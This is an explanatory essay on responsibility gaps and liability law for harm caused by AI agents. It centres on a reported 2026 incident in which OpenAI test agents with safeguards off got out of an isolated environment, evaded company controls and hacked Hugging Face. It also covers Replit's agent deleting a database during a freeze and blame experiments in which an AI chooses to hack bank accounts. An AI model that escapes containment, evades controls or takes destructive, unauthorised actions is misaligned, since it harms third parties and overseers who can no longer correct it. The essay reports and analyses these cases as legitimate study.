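One can argue that nobody was culpable. The test was worth running, because it is better for a company to find out what its models can do before it releases them, and it can't find out with the safeguards on. The staff kept the models in an isolated environment, and the agents got out through a flaw that even the software's developer didn't know about. When the responders found a serious problem, they shut the system down and repaired it within two days. Their leaders had incomplete information. Delangue himself said that the incident was possibly the first of its kind, and people are usually less to blame for failing to expect something unprecedented, as with the programmer who released a computer worm when worms were new.

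On this view, only a handful of small misjudgements by different people remain, and none of them seems to deserve much blame. Even taken together, they may deserve less blame than one would expect for an attack by hundreds of agents on another company. That would be a responsibility gap of the same kind as in the ferry disaster of 1987.

Bonta counters that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and still chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He says the company had been warning about cyberattacks by AI for nearly a decade, so it can hardly claim that the idea was new. In his view, talk of "rogue" AI only distracts from this.

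Calling the incident "entirely foreseeable" is too strong for early May, but much less so for July. The agents had already shown that they would get round OpenAI's controls when they could, although they had not reached another company before. The excuse that each person knew only a little is less convincing for a company than for its staff, since the company decides who tells what to whom. On the evidence so far, OpenAI was probably negligent by the time it resumed the tests, if not earlier, while the case against any particular employee is much weaker. That evidence comes largely from OpenAI's own account and from people who are suing it, so a trial could change these conclusions in either direction.

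If that is right, there is no large responsibility gap here, but the case counts against the strict tool view. The employee who started the run was the user in the most literal sense, yet is among the people least responsible for what happened.

### Taking responsibility without fault

Suppose, though, that OpenAI had done everything right, with three independent barriers and people watching day and night, and the agents had still got out. In *Mind the Gap* (2022), the philosopher Trystan Goetze argues that people who build autonomous systems should take responsibility for the harm these systems cause, even when they aren't at fault, because they are morally entangled with what they have made. Similarly, a parent whose small child breaks a neighbour's window may have been watching as carefully as anyone could, but it would be wrong of her to say that it had nothing to do with her.

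In an earlier paper, *Moral Entanglement* (2021), Goetze says that taking responsibility can mean accepting that one was at fault, taking on an obligation, or carrying one out. The parent wasn't at fault and shouldn't say she was, but she should go next door, apologise and offer to pay for the glass.

Kiener reached a similar conclusion about the lorry driver who hits a child through bad luck, but based it on the driver's part in the harm. Goetze stresses the relation between makers and what they make. The makers do not need to have agreed to anything beforehand, unlike the general in Champagne and Tonkens's proposal.

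OpenAI did some of what Goetze would ask. It helped Hugging Face investigate, contributed to its account of the incident, gave it access to models for its defence and published a long report. Delangue also asked for complete records of the agents' actions and computing power worth $100 million. By late July OpenAI had agreed to neither, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. The records seem close to something a maker owes a victim, because Hugging Face can't fully understand the attack without them. The request for computing power is harder to judge, since Delangue's figure is a demand and not a measure of what the attack cost.

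Goetze's idea is attractive because it gives people something to do for a victim when nobody is to blame, but it is less clear who should do it. Hundreds of people may have worked on a model, and an engineer who improved one small part of its training is only slightly entangled with it. A company may also find it convenient to "take responsibility" in this general sense, because it can sound as if it is admitting fault without doing so. When somebody was at fault, as seems likely in this case, the victims can reasonably want that acknowledged too.

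### The lawsuit

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement but hasn't sued. On 29 September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group sued because the obvious plaintiff was doing nothing, for what he called structural reasons, according to Bot Mutiny. The suit appears to be the first public attempt to hold a developer liable for harm caused by its own rogue systems, according to a CNBC report cited in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

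LASST claims that OpenAI broke California's law against hacking. It says about 700 agents took part, and that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards and given them tasks they couldn't solve in the intended way. It relies on a new California statute that bars companies from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously. It seeks only orders restricting what OpenAI does in future, not damages.

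The complaint tries to meet the "knowingly" requirement by two of the routes described above. It alleges that OpenAI's agents knowingly entered Hugging Face's systems, and that employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the claim that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were running amok. The warnings of June and July partly support this, because they show that people at OpenAI knew the agents were misbehaving inside its network. They don't show that anyone knew the agents would enter, or had entered, somebody else's.

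The same difficulty affects the remedy. One of the orders that LASST wants would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers, either itself or through its agents. If nobody at OpenAI knew about the break-in while it was happening, this order probably would not have forbidden it. Another would forbid the company from knowingly using an unfair business practice that threatens serious harm to the public. This second order is better, because a company can know how it runs its tests without knowing what they will lead to.

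LASST also has to show that it was harmed itself, because it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law. It says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to briefing regulators and the public about the incident. That injury is rather slight next to Hugging Face's, and it gives OpenAI an obvious point to challenge before a court considers who was to blame.

OpenAI called the break-in a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit". No ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026, so it is unclear whether a court will accept any of these arguments.

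Two later suits depend less on proving that anybody meant to hack. On 12 November, four advocacy groups, with Whitmer among their lawyers, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies over this and similar incidents. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists the others, including a false report to the Philadelphia police. Bonta sued OpenAI within days, accusing it of misleading the public about its safety and of being a public nuisance (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)). A public nuisance interferes with the rights of the community at large, as a factory does when it fouls the air, and a court can order the owner to fix it without finding that the owner intended the harm. As the state's attorney general, Bonta also doesn't need to show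 that his office lost any time because of the break-in.

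## An experiment on whom people blame for misuse and for misalignment

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked ordinary people to judge an invented case rather like the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which happened four months later. A man called Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". He doesn't mention banks or crime, but the AI decides that hacking hundreds of bank accounts is the best way to do this. The bank and its customers lose millions of dollars. Brown's position is much like that of the shopkeeper whose agent sent false invoices.

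Nearly 700 people in the UK and the US took part in the five experiments. Each participant read one version of the story and rated every party in it, including the AI, from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the result. Participants also estimated how likely the loss would have been without each party, a graded version of the but-for test. The ratings didn't have to add up to 100, so a participant could blame everyone fully or no one at all.

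In the first experiment, 50 people rated the AI's blame at 78 on average and Brown's at 45. They thought the AI had done more to cause the loss (80 against 42) and had been better able to foresee it (68 against 38). In their explanations, 26% referred to intent or foresight, 20% to autonomy and 18% to a broken norm.

### Who chose the crime

The second experiment varied how much the AI decided for itself. In the misuse version, Brown told it to get the money by breaking into accounts at the bank. In another version he asked only for money, as before. In the third he asked for nothing. He told the AI that he wanted to raise funds for a political campaign, and it concluded that money would increase its own influence and hacked the bank on its own initiative. A later experiment added the company that had developed the AI. The average blame ratings were:

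| What Brown did | Brown | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| told the AI to hack the bank | 87 | 47 | not in the story |
| asked only for money | 50 | 74 | not in the story |
| only talked about his plans | 49 | 73 | not in the story |
| told the AI to hack the bank; the developer had ignored a known danger | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| asked only for money; the developer had tested too little | 36 | 68 | 82 |

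People blamed whichever party the harmful aim came from, Brown or the AI, much more than the other. Few of them seem to hold the strict tool view, since even an AI that was following orders received a blame rating of 47, which is more than people would probably give a burglar's hammer.

Beyond that point, more independence made almost no difference. The AI and Brown each got about the same blame whether the AI chose both the goal and the means or only the means. People apparently cared about who had decided to commit a crime, and not much about what else the AI had decided. Brown still got an average rating of 49 for a conversation about his political plans, though individual ratings varied widely.

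Some of the contrast may come from the wording, which strongly suggested whom to blame. The misuse version called Brown "a malicious user", while the version in which he asked only for money stressed that the AI "took the initiative".

The third experiment swapped the roles: an AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. When the AI asked him only to generate money quickly, participants rated its blame at 26, about half of what they gave Brown for giving an AI the same instruction. They rated Brown's blame for deciding to hack the bank at 94, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same decision. This suggests that people judge a human more harshly than a machine for the same conduct. But the swap changed both parties at once, and asking for money may seem more innocent when the request goes to an adult who is free to refuse, whoever makes it. A version with two humans would have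 helped to separate these explanations.

### The careless developer

In the misuse version of the fourth experiment, the developer had found in testing that its AI could suggest ways to attack banks, and released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. In the version where Brown asked only for money, the developer hadn't tested the AI to the accepted standard, and experts said better tests could have predicted the failure. People blamed the developer about equally for ignoring the danger (78) and for not looking for it (82). This fits the knowledge condition, since a developer that didn't look for the danger should have known about it.

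Carro and Lagnado conclude that their results "run counter to the so-called responsibility gap", because people still held humans responsible after the AI had chosen the crime. This doesn't follow, even if the participants' judgements are correct. The developer was careless in both versions, and people who believe in responsibility gaps can agree that a careless developer is to blame. Matthias's elevator example assumes that the manufacturer did its job properly. Testing for a gap would require telling participants that the developer had run every reasonable check and that Brown had taken every reasonable precaution, which none of the five experiments did.

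Brown's blame also fell, from 50 to 36, in the version that added the developer, even though that version made his conduct worse. He left the AI unsupervised while he shopped for groceries, although the developer expected users to watch it. But this version also left out his political campaign. The first experiment had left it out too, and there his blame was 45. A drop from 45 to 36 could easily be chance in groups of this size.

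A similar drop in the fifth experiment is harder to dismiss. The story now described the AI as a language model that planned the steps and a tool that carried them out. Brown made the same request as before, but his blame fell to 28, while the model got 70 and the tool 79. Naming two parts of the machine shouldn't make its user less culpable. People may have spread the responsibility over more parties, though nobody had asked them to divide it.

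### Drivers, robots and guilty minds

Earlier experiments found that people could be lenient towards machines. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) described cars with two drivers, one who drove and one who was supposed to step in if the other made a mistake. Each driver could be a human or a machine. In every story the car killed a pedestrian, and participants rated each driver from 0 to 100 for blame and for causing the death. The two ratings were so similar that the researchers combined them.

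When only the second driver made a mistake, by swerving into the pedestrian, it hardly mattered what kind of driver it was. A machine got 84 and a human 87. The results changed when both drivers had failed to avoid the pedestrian:

| Who drove, and who was supposed to step in | First driver | Second driver |
|---|---|---|
| human, then machine | 78 | 53 |
| machine, then human | 57 | 73 |
| machine, then machine | 68 | 69 |

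A machine therefore got less blame for the same failure when a human had failed too. People had rated humans and machines as equally competent, so low expectations of the machine don't explain the difference. In another of the studies, the occupant of a fully autonomous car got about 30 despite having no part in the driving. That looks like the moral crumple zone, in which the nearest human takes the blame. But the makers of ordinary cars got between 18 and 36 when a human driver was at fault, so some participants may just be reluctant to give anyone zero.

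Awad and colleagues feared that juries would let manufacturers off too lightly in such cases, and suggested that safety might need national regulation. The Benavides jury put two-thirds of the fault on the driver but also ordered Tesla to pay $243 million. One verdict doesn't prove that Awad and colleagues were wrong about juries in general, but it shows that a jury can blame the driver more and still punish the manufacturer.

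In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) asked whether people think a machine can have a guilty mind. Their 513 American participants read about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. In some versions a dry season made many people ill, while in others heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered.

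Knowledge mattered far more than anything else. Participants blamed Jarvis much more when Jarvis knew about the pollution, and they were about as willing to say that the robot knew as that the human did. To check whether participants meant this only loosely, as one says that a thermostat knows the temperature, Stuart and Kneer also offered milder phrases, such as that Jarvis "had information" about the pollution. Participants didn't prefer these phrases for the robot.

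The exception was that participants blamed the robot less than the human or the company when the pollution made people ill. They even blamed it less than a robot whose pollution had done no harm, although people usually assign more blame for worse outcomes. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when there are real victims, people hold back from blaming the robot because they want to find the human who is really responsible. That is plausible, but the statistical evidence for the difference between the two robots is borderline, and Stuart and Kneer didn't ask participants whom else they had in mind.

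These findings are easier to reconcile than they look. Carro and Lagnado's AI got more blame than Brown because it chose a crime and he didn't. When a human and a machine do the same thing, people tend to blame the machine as much or less. This isn't a general law, since Kneer and Christen list several experiments in which people blamed robots more than humans. (Their own experiment, on Sparrow's robot aircraft, comes up below.)

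### Where the blame goes when nobody can blame the AI

A court can't find an AI at fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines what jurors who blame an AI do with that blame instead. In a November 2026 study, 199 Americans received some training in negligence law, and each judged two of four accidents. In one of the four, a scammer faked a kidnapping using a voice cloned from the victim's TikTok videos. In another, an AI lost someone's data.

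Participants first divided the fault between the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. Then they learned that an AI is not a legal person and divided the fault again without it. In the first round, 36% of participants gave the AI some of the fault. In the second, the AI's share often went to the user or the victim instead of the company. This happened in between 27% and 73% of the cases in which someone had blamed the AI, depending on the counting method.

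The range is wide partly because a larger share of the blame is hard to interpret. Suppose a juror assigns 50% to the AI, 40% to the deployer and 10% to the victim. If the juror couldn't blame the AI and kept the same proportions, the deployer would get 80% and the victim 20%. The victim's share would double even though the juror's view of who was worse hadn't changed. The increase would still reduce the victim's compensation. If she lost $100,000, most American rules would subtract her share, so she would get $80,000 instead of $90,000. Under the older rule of contributory negligence, a victim who is even 1% at fault gets nothing.

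Nguyen and colleagues chose cases close to the thresholds in rules that turn fault into compensation, so the victims in these stories had usually made some mistake. People might shift less blame to a victim who had done nothing wrong. In a final round, all the participants learned such rules and could see the resulting sums as they divided the fault again. Where a rule had a threshold, people rarely changed their answers by enough to cross it. Jurors who shift blame to a victim may therefore leave it there even when they can see how much compensation she loses.

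### What opinions can settle

These results don't show who is responsible. If every participant had given Brown 100 for telling an AI about his political plans, he would still have done nothing wrong. Stuart and Kneer accept that people may be mistaken to blame machines, but reply that blame is a social practice and that a widespread habit of blaming machines would eventually affect morality and law. The habit probably would affect how people behave and which laws they vote for, but blaming machines wouldn't become correct just because many people did it.

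The studies matter more directly to Da Silva's definition of a gap, which relies on robust intuitions about how much responsibility somebody should bear. Whether an intuition is robust is partly a psychological question. A robust intuition presumably shouldn't depend on irrelevant details, but people blamed Brown much less when the story named two parts of the AI. Their view of the developer varied much less, but the developer had done something wrong in every story.

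The experiments also didn't test whether people think there is a gap in Da Silva's sense, which depends on whether somebody ought to bear responsibility when no person or group was at fault. They measured only how much blame people thought each party deserved. Researchers could ask people whether anyone should answer for a bank hack that happened even though everyone took proper care, then ask the same about an equal loss caused by lightning. If people gave the same answers, the supposed gap would look like the house owner's wish to blame someone for a storm. If they thought someone should answer only for the hack, and still thought so after hearing how careful everyone had been, believers in gaps would have much better evidence than they have now.

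### The wish to punish

Danaher (2016), in *Robots, law and the retribution gap*, argues that robots will commonly create a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone but no one is a fitting target. When something causes serious harm, people look for a wrongdoer who deserves to suffer for it. Robots will cause more and more harm, but they lack the kind of mind that could deserve punishment, and their makers will often have neither intended the harm nor been reckless about it.

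He says people deserve punishment only for intent, recklessness or gross negligence, and that ordinary negligence isn't enough. So there can be a retribution gap even when somebody is to blame. If OpenAI's staff were merely negligent when they resumed their tests, they were to blame for the break-in, but perhaps none of them deserved prison.

Danaher expects three consequences. People may find scapegoats, or companies may provide them. People may lose faith in the law if it keeps failing to punish anyone, and some may turn to vigilantism. Those who think punishment should prevent harm, regardless of what anyone deserves, may find it easier to persuade others.

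Danaher also considers whether people might take their anger out on the machine, as Basil Fawlty does in the sitcom *Fawlty Towers* when he thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. If that were satisfying enough, there would be no unmet wish to punish. He replies that we would only be fooling ourselves, and that manufacturers could exploit this by designing robots that draw blame away from the company.

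The experiments support part of this account. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility gaps and retributive dispositions*, tested it with Sparrow's example of an aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. They told 307 people in the US, Japan and Germany that the pilot was either an experienced human or an AI, and asked how responsible the pilot and the general who had sent the aircraft were. Contrary to Sparrow's expectation, people were quite willing to hold the AI morally responsible. They also partly excused the general who had deployed it.

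People seem to find targets for blame easily, so this gap looks different from the one Danaher worried about, in which people search for a target and don't find one. Kneer and Christen point out that misplaced blame can therefore do harm in two ways, by falling on someone who took every care or by falling on the machine and excusing someone who didn't. The 49 that Brown received for talking about his campaign may be an example of blaming someone innocent. A general who sends out a badly tested aircraft would benefit if people blamed the aircraft instead.

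Danaher predicts that even when people blame a robot or its maker, they will tend to feel that justice hasn't been done. He points to the 2008 financial crisis, when many people wanted to see bankers punished and not just banks fined. These experiments asked about blame and responsibility, so they can't confirm or refute this prediction. Danaher also assumes that people are natural retributivists. Kneer and Christen call the evidence for this mixed, since other research suggests that people punish partly to improve behaviour.

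There is less evidence that retribution gaps weaken trust in the law. After Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe, people near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation. But prosecutors hadn't yet decided whether to charge anyone, and some attackers may just have disliked having test vehicles on their streets.

One could close the gap by making a company's senior managers answer for whatever its robots do, as commanders sometimes answer for their troops. Danaher warns that this can also produce scapegoats. An American military commission condemned the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for his soldiers' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly didn't know about the crimes. He also hadn't agreed to take the blame, unlike the general in Champagne and Tonkens's proposal.

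### Gaps that might be welcome

Danaher later came to think that we should welcome some responsibility gaps. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) centres on choices in which every option sacrifices something important. For example, a doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients has a duty to each and can't fulfil both. Whichever patient she saves, she may feel guilty about the other, and the family may blame her.

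People can pretend that such choices are easy, make them and live with the consequences, or hand them to somebody else. Handing them over usually just moves the burden. For example, social media companies employ moderators to decide what others may post, and some of the moderators suffer badly from what they have to see. As far as we know, a machine could make the decision without suffering. But Danaher thinks we get the full benefit only if we don't then look for a human to hold responsible for what it chose.

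He limits this argument to tragic choices and to machines we have good reason to trust, so it doesn't cover Brown's AI, which had no need to rob anyone, or Uber's car, which only had to brake. He also worries that people who delegate too often will get worse at making moral decisions.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegation doesn't remove responsibility. He argues that hospital managers who let a machine divide their budget are as responsible for what goes wrong as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate can be blameless even when the machine's choice has terrible consequences, and that nobody should have been blamed for a tragic choice in the first place.

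The second reply is convincing, but it makes the gap less interesting. A doctor who chooses carefully between two patients isn't culpable for the death of the one she couldn't save. The machine spares her guilt and other people's accusations, which is a real benefit. But she deserved no blame in the first place, so on Da Silva's definition there may be no gap here.

People would also probably excuse some who did not deserve it. Kneer and Christen's participants partly excused a general because an AI had flown the aircraft, even though bombing men who had surrendered was not a tragic choice. Hospital managers who wanted to close a ward to save money could probably get some of the same leniency by having a machine recommend the closure.

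## Laws that bar companies from blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". For example, if patients sued hospital managers who had closed a ward on an AI's advice, the managers could not defend themselves by saying that the AI had done it.

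In its analysis *AB 316* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee found no defendant who had won by blaming the AI. It cited a failed attempt in Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered Air Canada to pay him $812.02.

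In its analysis *AB 316* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection supported the bill, arguing that "AI are not responsible actors; they are tools used by human beings". In any lawsuit over harm from AI, it wrote, the question is which humans or corporations should be responsible. But the committee conceded that an AI will sometimes do things that its owner does not want and that nobody can trace to "a human design choice". It thought the bill could make a difference in such cases, although these are also the cases in which it is hardest to say what any human did wrong.

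### What a company may still argue

The bill that the committees examined contained only the ban. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would read it as excluding all evidence about how the AI behaved. In September 2025 the state Senate added amendments that clarified which defences and evidence remained, according to the California Legislature's floor analysis of *AB 316* (2025). A defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people, and may raise any other defence. A law firm's summary, JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*, calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

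Suppose a landlord near Lake Tahoe asks an AI agent to cut the heating bill for an apartment building. During a cold week, the agent turns off the heating in an empty apartment. A pipe freezes and bursts, and the water does $30,000 of damage to the downstairs tenant's belongings. The landlord is the user. The deployer is a building-services company that connected the agent to the boiler, and another company developed the model. The tenant sues all three for negligence.

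The landlord, the services company and the developer cannot escape liability by showing that the agent turned off the heating on its own. But the landlord can argue that the services company had promised to keep every room above freezing. The services company can reply that the landlord had disabled its frost alarm. The developer can show that it tested the model carefully and that the services company removed a limit the developer had recommended.

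If the jury assigns 60% of the fault to the services company, 30% to the landlord and 10% to the developer, their shares are $18,000, $9,000 and $3,000. California lets a victim collect all of an economic loss from any defendant who was at fault, so the tenant could get the full $30,000 from the developer, which could then seek reimbursement from the others. Quiggin would make the user and the developer jointly liable even when nobody can tell which of them made the mistake, but in California the tenant must first prove that each of them was negligent.

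If the jury finds that all three took reasonable care, the tenant gets nothing from this claim. The section stops the defendants from blaming the agent, but as the California Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out, plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case.

The law also leaves Matthias's argument almost intact. The manufacturer of his learning elevator claimed that it could not have predicted what the elevator would do that morning, not that the elevator was to blame. The final text protects this kind of evidence about foreseeability. In May 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted another committee's view that the bill was meant to rule out the argument that an AI "acted unforeseeably". Later amendments allowed much of that argument again. This was probably wise, because excluding it would have come close to making developers pay regardless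 of fault, and supporters said the bill did not do that.

The ban does stop a developer from arguing that its agent's decision broke the connection between the developer's carelessness and the harm, which might have appealed to a court. In negligence law, someone else's deliberate act can break that connection. If a builder carelessly leaves a ladder against a house and a burglar climbs it, a court may decide that the burglar, not the builder, caused the loss.

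The ban should also keep juries from assigning a share of the fault to the AI. But that share has to go to someone, and in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues it often went to the user or the victim. Section 1714.46 lets a company argue that either of them was at fault. The section also doesn't make up for a lack of intent, so the nonprofit suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in can cite it and still fail to show that anyone at the company acted knowingly.

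### Tools, employees and a company's own words

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, wants to reach a similar result without a new law. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he objected to language that treats AI agents as people, which he thought companies used to avoid liability. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson argued nobody asks what to do about a tool when it does what someone told it to do.

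This is convincing about agents that follow orders. In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026), Brinsa reports that Ferguson added that when companies had claimed to lose control of a system, records later showed it had done what it was told. That doesn't fit Replit's agent, which deleted a database during a freeze, or OpenAI's models, which nobody had told to enter Hugging Face. Brinsa makes a better point, that the agent that deleted PocketOS's data broke its written rules but never exceeded its access. The access a company gives an agent is often a better reason to hold the company responsible than the instructions it gives.

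Ferguson's remarks are not law. The FTC can act against unfair business practices, roughly those that cause consumers substantial harm they can't reasonably avoid, without enough benefit to outweigh it. This power is more useful than the hacking statutes because the FTC doesn't have to prove intent. But victims can't sue under the FTC's statute themselves. By early October the agency had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR.

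In 2024, as a commissioner, Ferguson opposed an FTC order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. He objected to penalising the company merely because customers might use the tool to deceive people. The FTC later set the order aside. Ferguson may therefore hold companies responsible only for what they direct or have reason to expect, which again leaves open who is responsible when an AI takes an unexpected misaligned action.

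In June 2026, a German court went further and held Google liable for the summaries its AI writes above search results, calling them "above all an expression of Google's business activities" (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). The court rejected the defences that users can check the facts and that they know not to trust AI blindly. A higher court could still disagree.

The second defence resembles the warning that "AI can make mistakes", which was too vague to help the shopkeeper. The defence is even weaker when the victim is the subject of a summary rather than its reader. One of Google's summaries falsely identified the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender, and he is suing the company in Ontario. A warning to readers does not protect him, and he never agreed to take the risk.

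Google can also foresee many such errors, much as the clinic in the cancer example could. Schneier, a security expert, cites tests that found mistakes in about 10% of the summaries, and calculates that 5 trillion searches a year would produce 16,000 bad summaries every second. This figure is too high because it assumes that every search produces a summary. But even a hundredth of it would be 160 a second, and Google would know that some of them were about real people.

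Schneier concludes from rulings like this one that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them, and that the law should treat them as it treats a company's human staff. He and Ferguson both want the company held responsible, although Schneier compares the AI to an employee and Ferguson compares it to a tool.

The comparison with employees works well for statements and contracts, because a company is usually bound by what its representative says or signs, whatever the representative was thinking. It works less well for accidents, because when a delivery driver runs someone over, the employer pays on the basis that the driver was careless. If an AI can't be careless in the legal sense, there is no fault to pass on to the company. Employers can also escape liability for something an employee did far outside the job, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wondered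 whether owners of rogue AI would try the same defense.

### Two European directives

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, even if they were not careless, and it expressly covers software. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) predicts that the directive will make it easier to get compensation for defective AI software.

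Under the directive, a product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. This avoids some of the problems with the traditional rule, which compared a machine with its specification. People are surely entitled to expect that a heating agent won't flood the apartment below, even if its specification doesn't mention flooding. Courts can take into account that a product keeps learning after it is sold. They can also presume a defect when the technical evidence is too difficult for the victim to obtain, so she may not have to explain what happened inside the model.

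The directive would still not help the strangers who paid the shopkeeper's false invoices, because it covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss. PocketOS would get nothing either, because the directive protects individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes. The directive also would not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, because the model that did most of the damage was a prototype that OpenAI never put on the market.

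A manufacturer can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless the country has removed this defence. Matthias's manufacturer would have to prove more than its own ignorance. But if it succeeded, the victim would bear the loss, even under a law that supposedly doesn't depend on fault.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to help victims who sued over a company's fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's breach of duty had caused what the AI did. Victims would still have had to establish the breach. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw little prospect of agreement.

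The incidents of 2026 have revived the idea. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for trying again. One concern is harm during testing, before a product is sold.

### The White House's preference for lawsuits

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety was to make creators "liable for what they build and generate". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, also argues that existing liability law works better than regulation.

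Taken literally, Bessent's words describe liability without fault, which existing American law mostly doesn't impose on AI companies. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose it if they think AI is socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence, which is difficult while nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care in AI. Calo still thinks negligence law can push companies to test more, as it has in computer security.

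A plaintiff can sometimes prove negligence without access to the inside of a model. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. A court can reasonably infer fault from that alone. The inference is less obvious when an agent does something that no earlier system has done, because there is no familiar standard like the rule against running a red light.

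Stanciuc also quotes Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston and fears that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Several proposals in Congress would change this, though none had become law by early December 2026. Under a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, developers would be liable if they did not reasonably restrict their models' ability to hack, so liability would still depend on how careful they had been. Representative Lori Trahan has published a draft that would make developers responsible for harm even if they were careful.

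The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). That describes a misaligned action almost exactly. The shopkeeper's victims would presumably have a claim against the developer without having to show that anyone meant to cheat them. But even if Congress passed the act, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

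### Liability without fault

In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is still the right standard if reasonable care can't remove the risk that an agent harms strangers. The main alternative is strict liability, under which someone pays for a harm however careful they were. Weil illustrates it in *Your AI Breaks It?* with someone who blasts dynamite near your house and a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off your hand. Both have to compensate you even if they took reasonable precautions, because the law treats such activities as abnormally dangerous. Weil thinks developing the most advanced AI is similar.

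Supporters can argue that this closes the gap that matters, because victims mostly need compensation and the public needs companies to be careful. Strict liability provides compensation directly and may encourage more care than negligence does. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent would earn its developer $5 million a year but would do $8 million of harm to strangers in that time, even after every reasonable precaution. Under a negligence rule, a careful developer would owe nothing and would release the agent. Under strict liability, it would lose $3 million a year, so it would have to find a better precaution, charge more or keep the agent off the market.

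It also gives companies a reason to look for precautions that no judge would have thought to require. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) discusses an objection by the legal scholar Kevin Frazier that it is too early to apply existing liability law because the norms of AI are still forming. Unsettled norms are a serious problem when courts must decide whether a company took reasonable care, but much less of one when the company pays whether or not it did.

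The opposing argument is that strict liability determines who pays but not who is to blame. If two developers' agents each do $1 million of harm, both developers must pay $1 million, even if the first ran every test that anyone could have expected and the second ignored a warning from its own engineers. Only the second deserves blame. The law reflects this difference, since punitive damages, like those in the Tesla verdict, are normally reserved for worse conduct than an ordinary accident.

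Strict liability could make culpability harder to discover. If a court doesn't need to know whether a company was careless, it may never ask, and the company may be willing to pay to keep the answer private. Victims would then receive compensation but no explanation. Investigations like the one into the Uber crash would matter more under strict liability, because lawsuits would reveal less.

The opponents are right that paying compensation doesn't make a careful company culpable, any more than signing a form made Champagne and Tonkens's general culpable. But supporters can fairly ask what problem remains once the victims have been compensated. If everybody took proper care, there may be nobody who deserves blame, and strict liability doesn't prevent us from blaming anyone who was careless.

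Separating payment from blame may also make blame more accurate. When a victim can be paid only if somebody was at fault, her lawyers have a strong reason to exaggerate the fault, and sympathetic jurors have a reason to believe them. Under strict liability, jurors can compensate her without calling a careful engineer reckless.

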